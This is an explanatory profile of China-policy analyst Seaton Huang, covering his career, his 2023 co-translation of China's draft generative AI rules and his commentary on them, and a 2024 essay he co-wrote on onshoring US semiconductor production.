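# Seaton Huang: Career and Published Work on China and Technology Policy

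## Education, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Hoover Institution

Seaton Huang is an American analyst of China and technology policy. His Stanford University staff profile, *Seaton Huang*, lists him as a geopolitical risk analyst at the Hoover Institution, the university's public policy research centre. He was previously a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and foreign policy think tank. People who follow Chinese AI policy are most likely to know his name from the draft rules on generative AI issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, which he helped translate into English in 2023. Readers who don't know Chinese depend on such translations, so the translators' training and experience are relevant.

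The public record of Huang's career consists mainly of three short, undated biographies, a CFR staff list and a couple of bylines. These sources mostly agree, but they differ on the name of one award and on his current employer, and none gives a start date for any of his jobs.

### Education and study in China

Huang received a BA from Northeastern University in 2019 and an MA from Columbia University in 2020. None of the biographies gives a subject for either degree. Stanford University also lists a National Merit Scholarship, an American award for strong high-school students, for 2015 to 2019. The dates suggest he entered Northeastern in 2015.

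In 2018, before finishing his BA, Huang held a Fulbright-Hays scholarship from the US Department of Education for advanced Chinese language immersion. *Seaton Huang*, a biography published by ValueChampion, the consumer finance website where he later worked, places him at Shaanxi Normal University in Xi'an that year but calls him a "Fulbright Fellow". The State Department's Fulbright Program, which sends individuals abroad to study, research or teach, is separate from Fulbright-Hays, which funds language and area studies. Stanford's full title for Huang's award includes "GPA", for Group Projects Abroad, a branch of Fulbright-Hays that funds universities and similar bodies to take groups overseas.

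ValueChampion most likely shortened the name of Huang's Fulbright-Hays scholarship. Stanford lists only that award, and DigiChina, the Stanford-hosted project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents, also calls him a Fulbright-Hays Scholar, though he could in principle have held both awards in one year. DigiChina says he is fluent in Mandarin and that he studied and worked in China under the scholarship, but it does not name an employer there.

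In 2019, Huang also received a Foreign Language and Area Studies Fellowship and a Ryoichi Sasakawa Young Leaders Fellowship. The first is a Department of Education award that supports students who study both a foreign language and the region where it is spoken. The second comes from the Sylff Association and the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. Judging by the year, he may have received them around the start of his master's at Columbia, but Stanford does not link either fellowship to a university.

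### Consumer finance at ValueChampion

Huang's first known job after Columbia was as a junior research analyst at ValueChampion, where he covered consumer finance products in Hong Kong. The company's biography of him describes him as a Columbia alumnus, which dates the text to 2020 or later. No source gives dates for the job, but his junior title and the lack of any mention of CFR in the biography suggest that it came before his CFR post.

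According to his ValueChampion biography, Huang had earlier studied the social and economic effects of mobile payment systems in China. He had also studied how well the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building and financing infrastructure abroad, was working in Central Asia. The biography gives no titles, dates or findings for this research, so it is evidence only of his interests. Still, the mobile payments topic shows that he was looking at the effects of a Chinese digital technology before he had a job in the field.

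### Research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations

Apart from the translation, the earliest dated evidence of Huang's time at CFR is from June 2023, when *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era* (Gordon, Mullen and Sacks, 2023) listed him among the contributing CFR staff as "Research Associate, Asia Studies". Susan Gordon and Michael Mullen chaired the task force behind the report, and David Sacks, a CFR fellow, directed the project and wrote the text. In the acknowledgements, Sacks thanks David Brostoff, Addis Goldman, Huang and Claire Tiunn for their "diligent research". The staff list has the other three as interns and Huang as the only research associate.

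A research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a junior staff member who mainly supports senior scholars and sometimes shares bylines with them. The background of Steven Honig, who currently holds the Asia studies post, gives an idea of what is usual. His CFR staff biography lists a master's in international relations and earlier work as a research assistant to two scholars. CFR also lists a February 2026 article on the US–Taiwan trade agreement by Sacks and Honig. Huang had shared a byline with Sacks two years earlier.

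Huang worked on the Taiwan report as supporting staff and had no vote in the consensus, so his opinions cannot be inferred from it. CFR sponsors such task forces but leaves them responsible for their own conclusions. The 17 members of this one spent more than six months on the project, and seven of them attached additional or dissenting views. Sacks takes responsibility for the content and does not specify which parts Huang researched. The report covers politics, economics and security, and it discusses at length Taiwan's place in the supply of computer chips, the subject of an article Huang published under his own name the following spring.

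Sacks is the only senior CFR scholar with a documented link to Huang's work. CFR's *David Sacks* lists his fields as US–China relations, US–Taiwan relations, relations across the Taiwan Strait and the political thought of Hans Morgenthau, a founder of realism in international relations. Sacks also co-directed a CFR task force on the Belt and Road Initiative. Its subject overlaps with Huang's earlier research, but there is no sign that Huang worked on the task force.

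CFR's work on Asia is broader than Sacks's fields. Gordon and colleagues list these CFR fellows among the observers of the Taiwan task force: Ian Johnson and Carl Minzner, for China studies; Sheila Smith, who writes mostly about Japan, for Asia-Pacific studies; and Manjari Chatterjee Miller, for India, Pakistan and South Asia. None of their biographies there mentions Huang.

Huang's DigiChina biography lists him as a research associate in both CFR's Asia Program and its Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. His listed subjects, for both China and the United States, are emerging technologies, cybersecurity, industrial and economic policy, and telecommunications and internet rules. DigiChina is the only source for the digital policy post, as CFR's staff list and the credit on his 2024 article mention only the Asia Program. He may have split his time between the programs for a while, or CFR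 may have printed only his main affiliation.

No source shows that Huang worked for Adam Segal, the head of the digital program. According to *Adam Segal*, a biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Segal directed CFR task forces on cyberspace, on an open and secure internet, and on innovation and national security, which helps show what the program covers. The biography also lists him as a senior adviser on cyberspace and digital policy at the State Department from April 2023 to June 2024. Both dated CFR publications that name Huang appeared in those months. Segal could have supervised Huang earlier, but the dated evidence points to Sacks as his supervisor.

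Neither his ValueChampion biography nor his DigiChina biography mentions AI by name. The omission probably means little, since "emerging technologies" would normally include AI and DigiChina published the translation of the AI rules. Still, the biographies better support calling him an analyst of Chinese technology policy than an AI specialist.

It is unclear exactly when Huang joined and left CFR. He must have started by spring 2023. If he worked on the Taiwan project from its beginning, he was there by the end of 2022, but Sacks does not say when Huang joined the project. The latest dated evidence of him at CFR is the April 2024 article. He had almost certainly left by February 2026, because Honig was co-signing with Sacks by then and CFR describes Honig as "the" research associate for Asia studies. DigiChina's biography still lists Huang at CFR, presumably because nobody has updated it.

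### Geopolitical risk analyst at the Hoover Institution

Stanford University lists Huang's present title as "Geopolitical Risk Analyst, Hoover Research", but gives no start date or project name. Herbert Hoover founded the Hoover Institution in 1919 as a collection of historical material from the end of the First World War. It is now a research centre for economics, politics, history and international affairs, and still keeps a large library and archive.

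A Hoover Institution job advertisement for a *Geopolitical Risk Analyst*, the same title as Huang's, suggests what his work there may involve. The post was with SECURE Analytics, a project that the National Science Foundation funds to protect American research from foreign interference. The analyst would study China's science and technology policies, talent programs and priorities for new technology, and would carry out due diligence on Chinese organisations, checking who they are and what ties they have. Much of this work involves reading Chinese policy documents, patents and publication records in the original. The two-year post, with possible renewal, required near-native Chinese and a bachelor's degree with three years of relevant experience, or an equivalent combination of education and experience. A master's degree was an advantage.

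The program behind the project is SECURE (Safeguarding the Entire Community of the US Research Ecosystem), which Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law whose subsidies for chip factories Huang wrote about at CFR. When the Hoover Institution announced the $67 million program, it named its research fellow Glenn Tiffert as leader of its share of the work and said he was assembling a team of geopolitical analysts, data engineers and programmers. Texas A&M University leads SECURE Analytics as a whole.

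Huang seems likely to be one of those analysts. His title and institution match the advertisement, and his Mandarin and policy experience fit its requirements. But the evidence is circumstantial, because neither Hoover nor Huang has named the project he works on. A separate Stanford University advertisement, *Geopolitical Risk Analyst*, now closed, has the same job title and also requires near-native Chinese, but it does not mention SECURE. Hoover may well have hired for the project more than once, or it may use the title elsewhere.

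The project's publications do not show whether Huang belongs to the team, because they list no individual authors. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025), the first in a series of advisories for American universities, names only the series editors, Tiffert and Kevin Gamache. It draws on Chinese-language policy documents to describe how Beijing has centralised control over research, and it includes generative AI among the industries the government wants to develop. The recommended citation for the second advisory, NSF SECURE Analytics' *PRC Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs Test US Research Security* (2026), credits the project as a whole. Neither advisory can be attributed to Huang. If he does belong to the team, the lack of any known byline since April 2024 would be easy to explain, because its analysts publish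 at least some of their work unsigned.

### Memberships and signed work

Stanford University lists three professional affiliations for Huang. He has been a Young Leader of Pacific Forum, a research institute that works on Indo-Pacific security, since 2022. Pacific Forum's *Next-Generation* describes the Young Leaders Program as bringing emerging experts aged 24 to 35 into policy discussions with senior figures, and puts its alumni in the thousands. In 2024 he joined the American Mandarin Society and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. These memberships show which professional circles he moves in, but not which dialogues he attended or what he argued there, and nothing connects him with any US–China talks on AI.

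Only two publications are known to carry Huang's name. One is the 2023 translation of the CAC's draft rules, which he produced with other translators for DigiChina. The other is *Onshoring Semiconductor Production*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which a CFR listing dates to 17 April 2024 and credits to David Sacks and Huang. It argues that moving chip production to the United States involves a trade-off between national security and economic efficiency. CFR takes no institutional positions and holds authors solely responsible for what they publish. Huang has no known signed work on US–China talks about AI safety, and none on Chinese AI regulation apart from the translation.

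## The 2023 translation of China's draft rules on generative AI

On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that generate text, images, audio, video or code, and it took public comments until 10 May. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and Chinese companies were rushing to offer similar products. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated all 21 articles of the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. DigiChina published the translation with the Chinese original below it.

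The four translators were Huang, then at CFR; Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board; Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina; and Rogier Creemers, who taught modern Chinese studies at Leiden University. DigiChina listed their names in random order, so Huang's name coming first does not mean he did most of the work, and the credit does not specify who translated which article. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief, edited the text, and the team consulted an alternative version from the site China Law Translate.

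Huang's translation of the Draft Measures doesn't show whether he agreed with them, but he also commented on them in a short signed piece for *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, DigiChina's online forum of invited specialists. That makes three signed publications, counting the translation and the 2024 article on chips.

### How the draft would have applied to one company

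Article 6 would have required a Chinese company to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file details of its algorithm before releasing a chatbot to the public. The assessment came from existing rules for online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", which roughly means services that can sway opinion or get people to act together. The filing system came from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in the DigiChina forum that the filing system requires developers to disclose how they trained their algorithms.

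Article 7 would also have made the company responsible for its training data. The data had to come from lawful sources and contain nothing that infringed intellectual property. Personal information needed the person's consent or another legal basis. The company also had to be able to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", which is very hard to do for billions of pages copied from the web. Article 8 required the company to give any people it hired to label data clear instructions and training, and to spot-check their work.

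The draft would have required users to give their real identities once the chatbot launched (Article 9). It would also have barred the company from using what users typed to build profiles of them, and from sharing their inputs with others (Article 11).

Article 4 required output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and to be true and accurate. It banned content ranging from subversion and separatism to false information and anything that might upset the economic or social order. If a company's chatbot falsely told a user that a certain bank was about to collapse, Article 5 would have made the company responsible as the producer of the statement, much as if an employee had written it. The company would also have been responsible if the statement came from another firm's app that used the company's model.

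Article 15 would have required the company to go beyond filtering out the answer and, within three months, stop the model from generating such content again through retraining or similar methods. Under Article 17, the CAC and other authorities could require information about the training data, the labelling rules and the underlying algorithms. The article does not make clear who would receive it. Caroline Meinhardt, a former DigiChina student editor, took the recipients to be users, but the reference to official requirements suggests that at least regulators would receive it.

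Article 20 directed regulators to penalize violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws did not cover a violation, regulators could issue warnings and order corrections. If the company refused to make them, or the violation was serious, regulators were to suspend or end the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, then about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine was small for a large technology company, so losing the service was the more serious penalty.

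### What the bilingual text shows about the translation

The translators mostly stayed close to the Chinese and put their explanations in square brackets. In Article 5, they followed "programmable interfaces" with "[i.e., APIs]", the usual English term for connections that let one program use another. In Article 2, they added "[mainland]" before "territory", indicating that the rules were not meant for Hong Kong or Macau.

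The translation is less consistent about the regulator's name. Article 6 has "state cyberspace and information department", with a bracketed note that this is the CAC. Article 7 has "state cybersecurity and informatization department", with no note. Both phrases translate 国家网信部门 and refer to the same agency, though a reader who doesn't know Chinese could easily think they were two. The mismatch may have arisen because four people worked on the text, but it doesn't show who translated which article.

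The translation of Article 20 contains a more serious mistake. In the English, regulators end a violator's "use of generative AI provider services", which sounds like cutting off a customer. The Chinese text refers to stopping the company from using generative AI to provide services.

Article 2, on the scope of the rules, is harder to judge. In English, the Draft Measures apply to the research, development and use of generative AI products "and to" the provision of services to the public. Toner quoted the first half in the forum and wondered why the draft covered research at all, when the remaining articles apply to providers. The translation may be partly responsible for this confusion. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the mainland public, which would exclude purely internal research. But the Chinese was evidently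 unclear too, since *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), treated the explicit exemption in the final rules as a major relief for model developers.

For people interested in AI safety, the most important choice in the translation is how to render 安全, which means both "safety" and "security". The translators rendered 安全评估 in Article 6 as "security assessment", and the word "safety" appears nowhere in their English text. Someone who searched it for evidence that China regulates AI safety would find nothing, while "safety assessment" might have suggested tests for dangerous capabilities. "Security" seems the better choice here because the procedure comes from rules about public opinion and social mobilisation.

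Others translate 安全 differently. Guo, a Chinese reporter, uses 安全评估 for a requirement in newer rules on human-like chatbots (Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a Latham & Watkins briefing on the same rules, uses "safety assessments". Zou and Zhang, two academics who studied the final version of the 2023 rules, use both "safety" and "security", as in risks to "information content safety and security".

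What the rules cover is therefore more informative than the translator's choice of English word. The Draft Measures dealt with political content, falsehoods, discrimination, privacy, addiction and harm to users' health. They did not mention models that escape human control or help people build weapons, two of the main worries in AI safety research. The closest provision, Article 19, required providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software.

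### Huang's view of the draft

In his forum comment, Huang argued that the censorship provisions were not new, since China had long regulated online content. He called "Socialist Core Values" a nebulous term for the general decorum expected of citizens. He was more interested in whether companies could comply.

Huang saw two likely ways to keep a chatbot within the limits. A company could train the chatbot on "pre-firewalled" information, presumably material that had already passed Chinese censorship. Or it could use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Huang thought either would take more staff or specialised software, and the security assessment would add to the work. He noted that the cybersecurity company QiAnXin and others were already exploring products and consulting services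 to help providers meet the requirements.

On intellectual property, Huang pointed out that regulators outside China had the same concerns, and he left open how a company could be sure that its training data did not infringe anyone's rights. On unfair competition, he saw a precedent in the rules on recommendation algorithms. For example, a search engine that used generative AI should not favour its owner's products.

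Huang concluded that Beijing and Chinese companies both seemed committed to generative AI, but that if the draft took effect, its legal and financial hurdles made it unclear whether the tools could be as productive, profitable and exciting to consumers in China as they were elsewhere. He did not say whether the rules were good or bad, or discuss catastrophic risks from AI.

The contributors wrote separately, and their expectations differed. Creemers agreed with Huang that the draft continued the CAC's older approach to online content. Paul Triolo, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, put more weight on what had changed. He saw a new problem for the regulator, because censors who relied on keywords could not simply apply that method to a system that writes a new answer to every question. The two positions are compatible, since Huang was writing about the policy's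 aims and Triolo mainly about the means of achieving them.

They disagreed more about the market. Haluza thought generative AI built within the rules could finally help China's weak market for business software grow, because developers could aim for politically safe uses in industry and administration. Creemers also expected narrower, task-specific products, in areas such as cars and household goods, with ample government support. Toner was more pessimistic. She accepted that strict data rules might lead Chinese teams to build better filters, but thought they would most likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign rivals. Huang's uncertainty puts him somewhere between Haluza and Toner.

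### What changed in the final rules

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an archive copy of China Law Translate's English version, shows how much the rules changed from the draft.

| | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
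|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public, as DigiChina translated it (Article 2) | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt (Article 2) |
| Accuracy of training data | Providers must be able to ensure it (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to increase it (Article 7) |
| After a bad output | Prevent a repeat within three months (Article 15) | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Article 14) |
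| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent (Article 20) | None of their own; fines under other laws remain possible (Article 21) |

The company with the chatbot would have welcomed most of these changes. It no longer had to guarantee that every answer was true, but it did have to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. The duty to prevent addiction now covered only minors. The explicit ban on profiling users and the real-name clause were dropped, although the Cybersecurity Law, which the draft had cited for the real-name requirement, still applied.

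But the final rules were stricter than the draft on some points. Providers had to report illegal content to the authorities, which Article 15 of the draft had not required. A new article allowed the CAC to have technical measures taken against foreign services that broke the rules. This partly answered a question from Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, two lawyers in the forum, about whether the draft covered providers outside China. Toner had wondered whether companies that offer models through APIs would remain liable. In substance they did, because the final definition of a provider includes them.

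A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment attributes the changes largely to pressure from within China. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The government also worried about a weak economy and falling behind American AI. The history calls the draft's accuracy standard effectively impossible to meet, which supports Huang's doubts about compliance. It does not suggest that the DigiChina forum influenced the CAC.

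### The rules in late 2026

The Interim Measures are still in force. In its November 2026 notice on filings under them, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, the CAC reported that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the process by 31 October. Another 955 apps and functions, which run on models already on file, had registered with local offices. These figures partly answer the question Huang left open. The rules have not kept Chinese companies from releasing large numbers of products, though the figures don't show whether those products make money. They also don't directly test his doubts, because he was writing about the stricter draft.

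China still has no comprehensive AI law, as DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) notes. The older rules on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media, apply alongside the Interim Measures. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also lists rules on labelling AI-generated content and AI ethics. Labelling has become an enforcement priority, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

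The rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban services from encouraging self-harm, fostering emotional dependence or manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. Latham & Watkins report that providers must carry out an assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The Hong Kong China News Agency explained in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) that the rules do not cover customer service bots and work assistants without sustained emotional interaction.

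The lawyer Sarah Zhao (Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*) sees these rules, together with new measures on ethics and on AI agents, as a response to gaps in the Interim Measures. Agents can plan tasks and use software tools with little human involvement, and Zhao says their risks include stolen credentials and leaked company data. The chatbots available in April 2023, when Huang and his fellow translators worked on the draft rules, mostly answered questions.

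## The 2024 essay on making chips in the United States

Huang wrote his April 2024 essay on chip production with David Sacks, although the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) page for it now names only Huang and gives no date. Both names appear in the CFR listing and in the archive of *RealEcon*, the CFR initiative on economic policy that published the essay. The omission is probably accidental, because Sacks's name is also missing from the page of a 2025 article that CFR elsewhere credits to him and Adam Segal. The subsidy awards in the essay are from March and April 2024, which fits the April date. Sacks is the CFR fellow who directed the Taiwan task force, not the investor of the same name who, according to his firm, Craft Ventures, became White House AI and crypto czar in 2025.

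The essay belongs to a series called "Trade-Offs", whose format helps explain why the essay makes no firm recommendation. In the opening piece, CFR's *Policymaking Is All About Trade-Offs*, the editors promised short essays that would each explain why one problem matters and set out possible solutions with their drawbacks. No source shows which parts Huang wrote, so its views can only be attributed to him and Sacks jointly.

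### The case for making chips at home

Sacks and Huang start with how much depends on chips. A car can need 3,000 chips, and a single Javelin anti-tank missile needs more than 250. By their figures, Taiwan makes 60% of the world's semiconductors and more than 90% of the most advanced ones, while the United States at the time made none of the most advanced. Official US estimates put Taiwan's share of American imports of the most sophisticated logic chips, which process information, at 44.2%. Sacks and Huang say this understates Taiwan's dominance. One likely reason is that many Taiwanese chips go to Southeast Asia for testing and packaging and then to factories around the world. They can therefore reach the United States inside finished products.

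The United States once made nearly 40% of the world's chips. Its companies then concentrated on design, which has the highest profit margins, and paid others to do the manufacturing. Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes. Sacks and Huang think this specialisation lowered costs and sped up innovation, but also made the industry rely heavily on Taiwan.

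The danger they discuss most is a US–China war over Taiwan. They cite a Bloomberg estimate that it could cut global output by as much as $10 trillion, and they attribute the damage mainly to a long halt in chip production and shipping. They also mention earthquakes, typhoons and droughts. Droughts are a risk because chip factories use vast amounts of water, which Taiwan has had to ration.

Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside about $39 billion to build and expand chip factories, known as fabs. The US government aimed to make 20% of the world's leading-edge chips at home by 2030. The essay lists three planned awards totaling more than half of the factory money: $8.5 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC and $6.4 billion for Samsung. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that Congress was also reacting to chip shortages during the pandemic, which had stopped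 car production and pushed up prices. Sacks and Huang leave out this motive.

The essay makes one significant mistake about the law. It describes the Act as delivering $280 billion in subsidies over ten years "to increase domestic semiconductor capacity". *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act*, a paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, explains that $280 billion is the total for the whole Act. About $200 billion of it was for research, workforce and economic development programs, and only $52.7 billion, a figure Carnegie also uses, was for semiconductors. The semiconductor money includes $39 billion for factories, and most of the rest is for chip research.

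The essay therefore overstates the chip money more than fivefold. The mistake barely affects its argument, because Sacks and Huang use the smaller sum when they ask whether the subsidies are large enough. They point out that one year of TSMC's capital spending nearly equals the Act's entire budget for boosting US manufacturing.

### What it would cost

Most of the essay's evidence on cost comes from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder. Chang called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility" and estimated that moving production to the United States could double the cost of chips. He also claimed that chips from a TSMC plant in the Pacific Northwest cost 50% more than those from Taiwan. Sacks and Huang expect chipmakers to pass higher costs on to customers.

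These numbers are weak evidence for a general forecast. They come from one man with a long connection to the company whose Taiwanese model is in question, and his two figures, 50% and a doubling, are quite far apart. Better figures may have been hard to find. The economists Bown and Wang (2024) reviewed government policy towards the industry and concluded that researchers had studied it too little.

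The essay is more persuasive on why the costs would be higher. TSMC's suppliers have developed around it in Taiwan, so it can repair and upgrade equipment quickly, and the United States had no comparable network. Sacks and Huang also mention Taiwan's undervalued currency, which makes its exports cheaper, and a perceived gap between Taiwanese and American workers in pay expectations, training and work ethic. They doubt that one round of subsidies would be enough. Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had suggested that more would be needed.

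The other drawback would be for Taiwan. Some people believe its chip industry acts as a "silicon shield" because an attack would cut off chips that China needs. Sacks and Segal (2025) add in *Unpacking TSMC's $100 Billion Investment in the United States* that the United States would be more likely to defend an island whose chips it relies on. Onshoring directly weakens this second protection because its purpose is to reduce that reliance. It weakens the first only if China can get the chips it needs elsewhere.

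Sacks and Huang don't say whether they believe in the shield. Their more concrete worry is that Beijing was already telling Taiwanese people that Washington meant to hollow out the island and then abandon it. American talk of risk had also made businesses reconsider investing in Taiwan. A weaker economy and less trust in the United States would make it harder for Taiwan to resist Chinese pressure.

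### Four other options

The essay ends with four policies that could replace or supplement the subsidies. Sacks and Huang clearly reject only one, the use of threats against Taiwan's chipmakers.

Friendshoring, which means moving production to friendly countries, would send more of the work to countries such as Japan, South Korea and Malaysia. All three have experience in making, testing or packaging chips, and their costs are lower than in the United States. The authors think these countries could probably still produce and ship chips during a war over Taiwan. That seems optimistic for Japan and South Korea, which are close to the likely fighting and host American forces. The essay does not discuss this risk. Friendshoring would clearly help, though, if an earthquake or a drought hit Taiwan.

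The United States could instead try to make a war less likely, either by promising explicitly to defend Taiwan or by spending more on Taiwan's military. Sacks and Huang seem sympathetic to this idea, reasoning that if fear of a conflict is the main motive for onshoring, stronger deterrence addresses that fear directly. But they don't consider whether an explicit promise might provoke Beijing, and deterrence would do nothing about natural disasters.

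The third option is coercion. Washington could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from Taiwan's factories, or refuse to service the machines they already have, unless they moved more production to the United States. The authors say this would "fundamentally damage" relations with Taiwan and leave the island far more exposed to Chinese pressure.

Finally, the government could give companies a reason to buy American chips. The CHIPS Act pays for factories, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy their chips at a higher price. Sacks and Huang suggest tax breaks for companies that buy US-made chips, or a rule that chips for national security uses must come from American factories. They describe no drawbacks, though taxpayers or the defence budget would have to cover the extra cost.

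### Subsidies as insurance

Chang's objection is strongest if the goal is to compete with Taiwan on price. *Silicon Triangle*, a report that the Hoover Institution (2023) produced with the Asia Society, instead treats a modest amount of new American capacity as insurance, and judges the subsidies mainly by how far they would reduce the short-term damage from a sudden, severe break in supply. The report says the United States can never be fully self-sufficient and should not try to be. It would give the money to whichever companies are most likely to deliver, American or foreign, and suggests faster environmental approval for the first plants. Huang now works at Hoover, but nothing connects him with this report.

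On this view, an American fab can be worth having even if its chips always cost more than Taiwanese ones, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns. The important questions are how much output would survive a crisis and whether it would include the chips that hospitals, power grids and weapons need. Sacks and Huang mention resilience throughout, but they don't estimate how much capacity would be enough.

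Dan Kim, the former chief economist of the government office that ran the CHIPS Act's subsidies, also saw the Act's aims as limited. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, he discussed why it was never meant to remove American exposure to China or Taiwan. If he is right, continued dependence on Taiwan would not by itself mean that the Act had failed. The conversation also covered whether to measure economic security by how quickly a country recovers from a disruption instead of by how much it makes at home.

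### Chip policy since 2024

TSMC's first Arizona fab began high-volume production in early 2025, less than a year after the essay appeared. It makes 4-nanometre chips, which Nvidia was then using in its most advanced AI processors. (Lower nanometre figures mean newer generations.) Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. It is supplying Apple alone with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

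The American effort was not futile, but Chang may still be right about costs. A plant can make money even if its chips cost more to make than Taiwanese ones, as long as customers pay more or subsidies cover some of the difference. Demand for AI chips has also grown much stronger since he made his estimates.

TSMC raised its US commitment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, and then to $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging facilities in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Most of this is still to be built. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that construction of the fifth fab began on 4 December 2026, with no public date for production. The second fab should start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second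 half of 2027. Taiwan was already mass-producing these chips when the essay came out, so Arizona will be at least three years behind.

It is too early to say whether the United States will reach its 20% goal. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* cites an industry estimate that investment could bring the American share of advanced capacity to at least 28%, but the industry has an interest in further support. Intel, which received the largest award on the essay's list, was still struggling in March 2025. Sacks and Segal expected TSMC to keep making most of its advanced chips in Taiwan in the near term.

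The essay's concern about Taiwanese trust has held up well. After the March 2025 announcement, Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang, warned that American expansion would weaken the silicon shield, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese officials had said a few weeks earlier that people in Taiwan feared losing TSMC to the United States. Taiwan's government replied that the most advanced processes would stay on the island. In an article that Huang did not co-write, Sacks and Segal were fairly hopeful about the relationship with Washington and argued that the United States would have a vital interest in Taiwan whatever happened to its chip industry.

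Washington has also used pressure, though milder than the essay described. President Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips, and in January 2026 the two sides reached a trade deal in which Taiwanese companies committed to directly invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Heritage credits the tariff threat. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the company's July increase to strong demand from American customers. Both probably mattered, and the $6.6 billion grant seems small compared with either. The deal doesn't disprove the essay's warning about coercion, because a tariff raises the price of Taiwan's exports, while cutting off equipment could eventually stop its factories.

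War on the Rocks (2025) analysed a 2025 proposal to have companies match the chips they import with American-made ones. Like the essay's purchasing idea, the proposal aims to create customers for American fabs, though there is no sign that the essay influenced it. It goes much further than Sacks and Huang, who suggested a requirement only for national security uses, with tax breaks for everyone else. It would also be hard to meet quickly while Taiwan still makes most advanced chips.

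In January 2026, the government introduced a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. Hwang Se-woong, a reporter for the Korean outlet iNews24, wrote in September that the government was preparing a broader tariff that would exempt chips made in the United States. It was also considering lower tariffs for companies that invest in American production. It had not yet announced the rates, the start date or the products covered.

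AI chips are the main target of the existing tariff, but chips for American data centres are exempt. A technology trade group estimates that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The group has an interest in keeping the exemption, so its figures may be high.

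In 2024, Sacks and Huang listed AI applications among the things that would cost more if chips became more expensive. They also noted that the most advanced chips support AI, and expected power to go to the countries that can develop, produce and use them. They did not discuss AI safety.
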